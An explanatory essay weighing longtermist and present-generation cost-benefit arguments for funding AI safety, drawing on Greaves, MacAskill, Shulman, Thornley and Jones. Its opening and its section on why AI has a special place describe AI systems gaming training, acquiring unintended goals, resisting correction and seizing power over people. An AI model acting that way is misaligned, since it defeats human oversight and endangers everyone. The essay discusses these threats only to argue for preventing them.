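# Longtermism and global catastrophic risk reduction as reasons to prioritise AI safety

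## What are longtermism and global catastrophic risk reduction?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Global catastrophic risk reduction is the work of making worldwide disasters, such as nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and those caused by artificial intelligence (AI), less likely or less deadly. People who call for more work on AI safety draw on both. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that such disasters matter both because they could kill billions of people and because they could end humanity or cause civilisation to collapse permanently.

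AI safety work tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to delay deploying powerful systems until engineers have tested them properly. Some researchers expect a catastrophe without this work because developers have already trained systems that score well by unintended means or acquire unintended goals. They think a far more capable system of that kind could perform well in training, then resist correction once people could no longer stop it.

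### Longtermism and strong longtermism

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017 and later settled on two definitions. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, as quoted in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism*, he counts making the long-term future go better as "a" key moral priority under longtermism, and as "the" key moral priority under strong longtermism. A longtermist can rank the far future alongside global poverty as one serious cause among several, while a strong longtermist thinks that in today's most important decisions the effects on the far future outweigh everything else. MacAskill's 2017 definition was of the strong kind, which may be why people still use "longtermism" for both views.

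The Centre for Effective Altruism bases longtermism on three ideas: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and people today can affect how good or bad the future is. Only the first is a moral claim. A critic can accept it and still reject longtermism, for instance because she doubts that anyone can foresee the effects of today's policies in three hundred years.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, state the strong view more exactly. They separate a claim about value, which philosophers call axiological, from a claim about what people ought to do, which they call deontic. The axiological claim covers the most important decisions that people face today, and the examples they argue from are how a society or an individual spends money when any cause is open, and how a person chooses a career. It has two clauses:

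- Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

If the first clause is true, a decision-maker can draw up a shortlist by looking only at far-future effects. The deontic claim needs a separate argument, because many moral theories do not require people always to do what is best.

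Greaves and MacAskill start the far future "a surprisingly long time" after the decision, and suggest 100 years, so that most of the lives of today's children and grandchildren fall in the near future. They judge options by what the decision-maker could know at the time, not by how things turn out. They accept that people can do a great deal of good in the near future, but hold that the good they can do in the far future is many times greater.

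### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The term "extinction" needs careful definition because not every way humanity could end would be a disaster. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry can only be about premature extinction. Nor would it be a disaster in itself if humans slowly evolved into another species, or left an uninhabitable Earth for equally good lives elsewhere. She therefore refines the concept to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Greaves allows that if AI without feelings displaced humanity and then created large numbers of other beings with good lives, the result need not be an existential catastrophe, even though every human would be gone. Anyone concerned only with people alive today would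 still consider it about the worst possible outcome.

An existential risk is a wider notion. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, follows the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2013: a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that it will survive but lose, drastically and for good, its chance of developing in a desirable way. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter version, which Shulman and Thornley adopt, is that an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. Greaves lists cases in which humanity survives:

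- A nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns.
- An oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world.
- Extreme climate change permanently lowers the number of people whom the Earth can support.

The regime is an example of lock-in, a state of the world that becomes very hard to reverse.

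These cases are existential because the loss is permanent. Shulman and Thornley note that a nuclear war would not qualify if humanity recovered after many thousands of years, even if the war had killed billions. But nobody can observe at the time whether a loss is permanent. Greaves gives the example of an observer just after a totalitarian takeover, who could not know for certain that the regime would last. This is a reason to define existential catastrophe by the expected loss from an event, and she explores definitions of this kind.

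Global catastrophic risk is the loosest term. In their edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use it for risks that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They sort risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by intensity, from barely noticeable through endurable to terminal. A global catastrophic risk is at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity. Existential risks are an especially severe subset.

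*Global Catastrophic Risks* deliberately sets no exact threshold. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small, while one that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage would qualify. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more, which treats the book's example of a qualifying disaster as the minimum.

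Other writers require far more deaths before they call an event a catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as experts on the threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. For the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Shulman and Thornley reserve "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people.

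| Who uses it | What qualifies as a global catastrophe | Deaths as a share of about 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses clearly qualifies; smaller disasters may | about 0.1% |
| The 2022 forecasting tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | more than 10%, or about 800 million |
| Shulman and Thornley | At least 5 billion deaths | about 60% |

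The highest of these figures is 500 times the lowest, and the choice between them affects how the risk can be estimated. Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition covers the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. By Shulman and Thornley's definition, there has never been a global catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases.

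Forecasts also depend on the death toll used to define a catastrophe. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. An estimate of the "risk of global catastrophe" therefore means little without the death toll that defines it. The two groups disagreed even when they used the same definition. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

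### A moral view and a class of dangers

Longtermism is a claim about what matters, while global catastrophic risk reduction is the aim of preventing a category of events, so the two are not competing philosophies. People can want to prevent global catastrophes for almost any moral reason, and someone with no interest in the far future might devote a career to stopping pandemics. A longtermist might decide that the best way to help the far future is to reform political institutions before some arrangement becomes locked in, which need not involve preventing a mass-casualty disaster.

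Greaves points to philosophers, including Samuel Scheffler, who have explored reasons other than lost happiness to think that premature extinction might be enormously bad. She also expects that people who deny this would still regard a permanent tyranny enabled by technology as a catastrophe on the largest scale.

People use "global catastrophic risk reduction" in two senses, because the phrase doesn't imply a particular moral theory. On the narrow reading, only people alive now and the next few generations count. Shulman and Thornley argue from an even stricter version, which counts only the present generation, and use cost-benefit analysis to conclude that governments should do much more against catastrophes. On the plural reading, the phrase implies no position on future generations, and donors, voters and officials with different values fund the same work for different reasons. Shulman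 and Thornley's policy recommendation suits this reading well. They want longtermists to politically support a catastrophe policy that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify, because it would leave both the present generation and the long-term future much better off than they are under current policy.

The narrow and plural readings lead to different conclusions about projects that do little for anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge designed to help civilisation recover after a future disaster. The narrow reading gives little reason to build one, but on the plural reading, donors who care about the far future may build it with their own money, and their allies need not object. Some organisations have changed their labels from longtermism to catastrophic risk, but it is not clear from the new label alone which reading they have in mind.

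The longtermist case for AI safety rests on the value of the far future. The catastrophic-risk case, which follows the narrow reading, rests on deaths and damage among people alive now and the next few generations. A person can accept both arguments.

### When a disaster strikes and why it matters

Longtermism also applies to disasters that are only a few years away, though readers new to the subject often assume that longtermists worry only about distant ones. A disaster is a longtermist concern because of its effect on future people, whenever it happens. Suppose that an AI disaster killed everyone in 2030. On the catastrophic-risk case, the deaths of some eight billion people would be reason enough to prevent it. A longtermist would add that nobody would be alive in 2130 or 3030 either, and would give most of the weight to the people who would otherwise have lived in those later centuries.

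Greaves similarly says that people who classify an event as an existential catastrophe are thinking mainly of its effects on the whole future, and less of the harm within the event itself. Greaves and MacAskill compare humanity to an imprudent teenager. A teenager may have to choose what to study this year, but the choice is important because it affects the rest of their life. So the belief that dangerous AI will arrive soon is no evidence against longtermism, and someone who holds it can still be a longtermist.

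The same distinction applies to slow dangers. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote in 2008 that greenhouse gas emissions posed no significant globally catastrophic risk for several decades, and that the concern was effects that build up over many decades or even centuries. A longtermist has a reason to act today to prevent damage in 2300, if acting today would help, while someone who counts only people alive now and their near descendants has little reason to.

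### The benefit of reducing a risk

A simple formula shows where the two cases part. If some piece of work cuts the probability of a catastrophe by d, then

benefit = d × (harm to people now + w × value of the lost future)

Here d is an absolute change in probability, so a fall from 10% to 9% gives d = 0.01. "People now" includes the next few generations. The weight w runs from 0, for someone who gives the far future no weight, to 1, for someone who counts a far-future life as much as a life today.

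The benefit depends heavily on w. Suppose a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, and the work cuts its risk by one in a million. In the smallest future scenario that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, humanity stays on Earth for 10,000 more centuries with 10 billion lives in each, so the disaster would also prevent 100 trillion future lives. With w = 0, the benefit is 8,000 expected lives, however large the future is. With w = 1, the future adds another 100 million. The two terms are equal when w is 1 in 12,500, so a person can discount the far future heavily and still find that it accounts for most of the benefit.

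Bostrom and Cirkovic likewise write that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than other global catastrophes depends "very sensitively" on how much weight one gives to the lives of possible future people. This weight, w, is high on the total view, which measures a population's value by the sum of the welfare in it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so the loss of people who would never have existed may count for nothing. Pure time preference, which gives welfare less weight only because it comes later, also lowers w. People also disagree about how valuable the lost future would be. Greaves notes that views which put much more weight on suffering than on happiness are less likely to imply that extinction would be bad.

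The two cases differ mainly in w, and that difference matters more for some dangers than for others. If a pandemic killed a billion people but civilisation soon recovered, little of the future would be lost, so a longtermist would value preventing it about as much as anyone else would. A permanent world dictatorship that took power with few deaths could do modest harm to people now and enormous harm to everyone after them. It would rank well below the pandemic if w were zero, but far above it if w were near one.

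## How does longtermism lead to AI safety?

The longtermist argument for AI safety starts from three ideas: future people matter, there could be very many of them, and people today can affect how the future goes. It also requires that some of these effects last, and that making AI safe is among the most effective ways to have a lasting effect. A person who believes that the far future matters enormously may reject either of these further claims, and so see no reason to spend money on AI safety.

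*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, argues that even a conservative estimate of the expected future population is enormous, and that all the consequences of an action matter, whenever they happen. The argument assumes that people who may never exist matter in this way, which some philosophers dispute, and that today's actions have lasting effects, which sceptics doubt. AI became part of the argument rather late.

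### How the argument developed

An early version of the argument was about settling space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying colonisation of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed 10^13 stars, each with computers that perform 10^42 operations per second, and used a typical estimate of 10^17 operations per second for one human brain. The computers could then simulate 10^38 lives per century, so each second of delay loses about 10^29 potential lives. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, he estimated a loss of more than 10^13 potential lives per second.

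Bostrom concluded that humanity should be careful rather than hurry to settle other galaxies, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically delay settlement by only years or decades. So even a small change in the chance of ever settling them outweighs a change in the date. A utilitarian who wants as much total welfare as possible should therefore aim above all to reduce existential risk.

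A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on space travel. If Earth can support a billion people at a time and stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. He repeated the calculation for a future of 10^52 simulated lives, giving that figure a 1% chance of being right, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. His inputs multiply out to ten billion times more than that. An error this large makes no difference to his conclusion, which is a reason to be wary of arguing with numbers of this size.

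Bostrom derived from these sums a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He thought most of the risk came from future technology, and listed machine intelligence alongside advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology.

Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), broadened the goal from survival to the whole path along which humanity's descendants develop. Ord later expressed this idea mathematically in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the value of the future, and the area between the old curve and the new one is the value of changing its course. Preventing extinction stops the curve from dropping to zero, but raising it slightly for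 a million years could also be worth a great deal.

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the thesis, Beckstead wrote that existential risk becomes the top global priority if one adds up benefits across people and weighs them strictly by their probability. If those conditions are relaxed significantly, Beckstead added, health in the developing world and other causes become more pressing.

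### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill made the argument easier to check by asking how much good money can do. Their benchmark for the near future is distributing malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then look for spending that does many times more good for people in the far future.

They estimate how many such people there could be using six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. "Digital life" means conscious beings that run on computers.

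| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

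Since nobody knows which scenario will come true, Greaves and MacAskill use the expected number of lives, an average that weights each scenario by its probability. The largest scenarios dominate this average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 lives, however the other 99.99% is divided among other scenarios. By comparison, a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average.

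Their main estimate is 10^24 expected lives, which they believe is too low. They also offer a "low" estimate of 10^18 and, for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital life, a "restricted" estimate of 10^14.

The value of reducing extinction risk can be estimated by multiplying the reduction in probability by the expected number of future lives. If that number is 10^14, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion is worth 10^14 × 10^-9 = 10^5, or 100,000 lives. A population estimate ten times higher would make the result ten times higher.

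Greaves and MacAskill note that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%, but they assume only 0.1% over the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Preventing 1% would lower the risk by 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000. Each $100 is one ten-millionth of that spending, so it would lower the risk by one in a trillion. With 10^14 lives at stake, each $100 would save 100 lives on average.

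| Expected future lives | A one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk | $100 on AI safety | $100 on pandemics | $100 on asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (restricted) | 100,000 lives | 100 lives | 0.02 lives | 0.00003 lives |
| 10^18 (low) | 1 billion lives | 1 million lives | 200 lives | 0.3 lives |
| 10^24 (main) | 10^15 lives | 1 trillion lives | 200 million lives | 300,000 lives |

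On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000. The case for it therefore doesn't depend on humanity settling the galaxy. On these inputs, AI safety would match bednets with only 25 billion expected future lives, about three times the number of people alive today.

AI safety ranks highest of the causes compared, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate what it would cost to find the rest, whereas Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They cite surveys for the size of the AI risk, but the estimate that $1 billion would remove 1% of it is their own.

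Greaves and MacAskill also test less favourable inputs. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives on the restricted population estimate, far fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call this combination of inputs unreasonable but accept that the matter is contentious, and they list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points in their case. If there are 10^18 future lives, $100 saves 10 lives even with these inputs. A sceptic who accepts that population estimate would have to believe that the spending achieves practically nothing, or that it does as much harm as good.

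### Why AI has a special place

Most of what people do today will probably make no predictable difference in ten thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions that tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. If the world could soon enter either a good persistent state or a bad one, changing the odds now has effects that last as long as the state does. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again.

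AI could cause extinction, but it could also permanently set the character of a civilisation that survives. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this might happen. In a takeover, an AI system about as capable as a human improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. It has an incentive to seize power and to eliminate or permanently suppress people, because more resources and fewer threats would help it achieve whatever aims it has. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian country develops such a system first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and an AI army prevent any rebellion, and before he dies the leader hands power to an AI that shares his goals. Society would then lose the chance to change course that a human dictator's death gives it, because an AI ruler would not age and could copy itself indefinitely.

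Bostrom's classification of existential risks had already included such outcomes. Besides extinction, he listed "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches its full technological capability but in a way that is dismal and cannot be fixed. He complained that most discussion had been about extinction alone.

Some people support AI safety because AI could lead to a bad future with many people in it, even though the argument from extinction would not persuade them. Preventing extinction does good mostly by letting more people exist, and many moral views put little value on that. But if a huge population will exist under AI rule anyway, safety work could make those lives better, which nearly every view counts as an improvement. The same reasoning applies to people who expect the future to contain more misery than happiness, and so have no reason, on balance, to want humanity to last longer.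 If a civilisation will last for a very long time whatever they do, they still have good reason to want it to be less cruel.

This wider appeal has limits. The figure of 100 lives per $100 is for catastrophes at least as bad as extinction. If a takeover left a civilisation half as valuable as it would otherwise have been, preventing it would be worth half as much as preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill also suggest that the population under an AI ruler might consist almost entirely of AIs. Their restricted estimate gives no credence to digital life, so on that estimate a world of AIs contains nobody whose life can go well or badly, and a takeover that leaves no humans is equivalent to extinction. For a reader who accepts only that estimate, the wider appeal applies only to futures in which many humans survive under AI rule.

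### How much should go to AI safety?

These calculations estimate the value of spending one more dollar, which does the most good where little has been spent already. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021, the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending under $30 million a year on it. They say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world output already went to the best ways of improving the far future.

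Greaves and Tarsney (2023) argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that, for this and other reasons, the standard argument supports a weaker conclusion than many longtermists draw. They call this weaker conclusion minimal longtermism. It holds that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources towards reducing existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism goes further in three respects.

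| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What improves the far future | Perhaps only work aimed fairly directly at existential risks from technology | A very wide variety of actions |
| Which decisions it covers | Unrestricted giving, career choice and regulation in a few areas | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| How much it would redirect | Perhaps less than 2% of world output | Possibly more than 50%, for decades |

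On the minimal view, AI safety is one of the strongest candidates for new money, but it may not remain so for long. "Minimal" is relative, though. Greaves and Tarsney use an illustrative figure of about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of world output, for present spending on existential risk. Spending 2% of world output would be a 2,000-fold increase, shared among AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and other dangers.

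On the expansive view, the total is far larger, but AI safety has more competitors. Greaves and Tarsney think the most promising additions are investing money for altruists to spend centuries from now and trying to bring forward the settlement of space. They are unconvinced by the case for speeding up economic growth and very uncertain about attempts to improve humanity's values permanently. They think expansive longtermism may be true but that the arguments for it are much more speculative.

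The right amount depends on how fast the returns diminish. Greaves and Tarsney work through a model in which every doubling of spending buys the same additional benefit, so that a further dollar does half as much good once spending has doubled. Society divides its output between present consumption and reducing existential risk. Let R be the good that a dollar spent on existential risk does today, divided by the good that it would do for someone living on $500 a year. The best split is the one at which a further dollar does equal good in either use, which gives

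risk spending ÷ consumption = R × 0.001% ÷ 4% = R ÷ 4,000

The world now spends 0.001% of its output on reducing existential risk, and 4% would be enough to give everyone $500 a year. The best share to spend on existential risk is about 0.25% of world output if R is 10, and 71% if R is 10,000. Greaves and Tarsney consider both ends of this range reasonable and report that longtermists hold views at each.

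Greaves and MacAskill's restricted figure for AI is 4,000 times their figure for bednets. Under the same formula, that would mean spending half of world output on reducing existential risk, and their main estimate would mean spending practically all of it. The comparison is rough because bednets and cash for the poor are different benchmarks. But anyone who takes even their most cautious AI figure literally is close to the expansive view on money. The model may well fail at such extremes, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work it draws on, claims only that it holds for a middle range of spending.

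Spending large sums on reducing existential risk need not cause hardship for people today. Greaves and Tarsney imagine two societies. In the first, a bleak one, most workers do nothing but guard against existential threats. In the second, technical work on AI and similar dangers soon runs into diminishing returns, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity, which people would want anyway. They find the bleak society somewhat less plausible because they doubt that people would put up with it.

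Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They think these conditions hold for a donor deciding where to give a fixed sum, or a graduate choosing between AI safety and development economics. Some philosophers reply that tiny benefits to many separate people do not add up to an obligation. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also excuse people from voting or cutting their carbon emissions, but they concede that voting does not require anyone to pass over identifiable people whose lives they could save.

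### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Multiplying a very small probability by a large enough benefit can justify almost anything. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always recommends such gambles when the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

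They offer two replies. One, which they take from Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. Imagine a person who is certain to receive a modest benefit and is repeatedly offered a vastly bigger one at a slightly lower probability. Accepting every exchange leaves that person with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, but refusing one means holding that no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a minute drop in its probability. That seems wrong too, though it does not make the tiny chance any more attractive.

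The other reply from defenders of AI safety is that the probabilities are not so small, since a 1–10% chance of catastrophe is nothing like a one-in-a-trillion gamble. But the probability that matters here is the chance that the money or work makes the difference. If the risk is 5% and a gift lowers it by one in ten billion, the donor has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe.

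The reply still works for a large spender. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People routinely act on smaller chances. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and few people would call it fanatical to wear a helmet.

The probabilities are much less reassuring for a single donor. A gift of $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so its chance of averting a catastrophe is one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill's nearest everyday comparison is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that this is why people wear one. A researcher may do better. If a whole career contributes as much as $10 million of spending, an illustrative guess, its chance of averting a catastrophe is one in ten million, which is still only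 a tenth of the cyclist's risk.

So the reply applies to a government or a very large foundation, but not to the small change that a single donor makes, and probably not to a typical researcher. Greaves and MacAskill accept that things are "less clear" for individuals, although they are inclined to distrust people's intuitions about very low probabilities. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also suggest that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

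An individual donor could reply by thinking of herself as part of a group. Suppose that 100,000 people with $10,000 each refuse to give because one in ten billion is too small a chance to act on. Together they have turned down the same one-in-100,000 chance that a foundation with $1 billion would have been right to take. It seems odd for the decision to depend on how many people hold the money. But a donor can fairly answer that she controls only her own gift, and that her choice doesn't affect whether the others give.

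Very small probabilities also affect the population estimates. The low estimate of 10^18 lives comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of the Solar System scenario without digital life. Someone who prefers to ignore such remote possibilities can use the restricted estimate, on which $10,000 spent on AI safety still saves 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 if spent on bednets. This avoids speculating about space, but her own chance of making a difference is still one in ten billion. If she will not act on a chance that small, she can consistently buy bednets with her own money and vote for a government that would spend the billion on AI safety.

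## Is AI safety worth funding if only people alive now count?

A person who gives the far future no weight can still want governments and donors to fund AI safety, but the two have different alternatives. For a government, the work is worth funding if its citizens would gain more from it than they pay, and they would even if it achieves rather little. A donor who cares equally about people everywhere has to compare it with global health, where saving a life is cheap. Whether AI safety would save more lives per dollar depends on how large the risk is, how soon it comes and how much other people already spend.

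### What a government pays to save a life

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Economists ask people what they would pay to be slightly safer, or infer it from behaviour, such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $7 million. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

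Richard Posner used values of this kind in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid the worst disasters. Baum argued in 2015 that the case for preventing catastrophes does not need to appeal to the far future. Shulman and Thornley name both as forerunners of their own calculation of whether the US government should pay for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

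Shulman and Thornley take most of their risk estimates from Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world has fewer than 9 billion. An average American would therefore have about a 1% chance of dying in a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

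The calculation then has five steps:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over a decade and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points (pp).
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 pp. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
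4. The government pays at the start but the benefit comes only at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance, reduces the benefit to $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is about $517 billion.

So the package is worth its cost even if the government ignores foreigners and everyone born after 2025. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious inputs. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. They also leave out the lives the package would save in smaller disasters.

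The result is less secure if the government values lives as health services often do. American medical analysts have long used a threshold of $50,000 for a year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley note that updating this for inflation and growth gives more than $100,000. At $100,000, the 0.1 percentage point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At the old threshold it would be worth half as much, and the package as a whole would cost more than its benefits are worth on the cautious estimate of its effect.

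### How much the AI work has to achieve

The weakest input is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. This restates the estimate in a form that is easier to picture, but gives no new reason to believe it.

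Whether a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is modest depends on how large the risk was. The package would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk if it is 1.85% per decade, but more than half if it is ten times smaller. The five steps do not include Ord's estimates, but the first step would be hard to accept without something like them.

The package could pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI work achieved nothing, so passing doesn't prove that the AI work is worth funding. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion in costs. Nearly $300 billion of that is for biological threats, including a network that would monitor water and sewage for new pathogens, and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The biological measures might pay for themselves without preventing any global catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual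 chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures cost per year.

The same cautious figures give a break-even point for the AI work alone. If cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, which is a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Counting only Americans alive today raises the break-even point to about 0.002 percentage points, and using the old medical threshold raises it to only about 0.005.

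Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% per decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove roughly 1/700 of the decade's risk. That is a low bar for a decade of work on AI safety and governance. But a sceptic who thinks the risk is 100 times smaller would have to believe that the same money could remove about 15% of it, so the low cost of the work isn't enough to settle the question for her.

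### How much would be the right amount?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers how much a government should spend in total, rather than whether a single project is worth its cost. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts, he writes, think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person.

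That would be the value of removing the danger completely. To allow for spending that only reduces it, Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety, and who faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. The person should spend on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. Jones writes this condition as

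s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of GDP that goes to safety. "Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption, which is about 180 for an average American. Jones thinks it plausible that effectiveness is at least 0.01. With a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so about 1.8% of GDP should go to safety.

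The fuller version of the model includes diminishing returns. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
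|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, still with no weight on future generations. In 65% of the simulations the best share was at least 1%, but in a third it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

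These shares seem too high even on Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost. This discrepancy appears to arise because Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption but weighs it against a ten-year sacrifice as if that sacrifice lasted one year.

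Counting all ten years of sacrifice makes the value of life in the formula ten times smaller. The share of GDP given by the rule of thumb then falls from 1.8% to about 0.18%, which is still around $55 billion a year. The result changes much more in the fuller model. In its baseline, even the first dollars spent on safety would return less than half of what they cost, so the best share would be zero.

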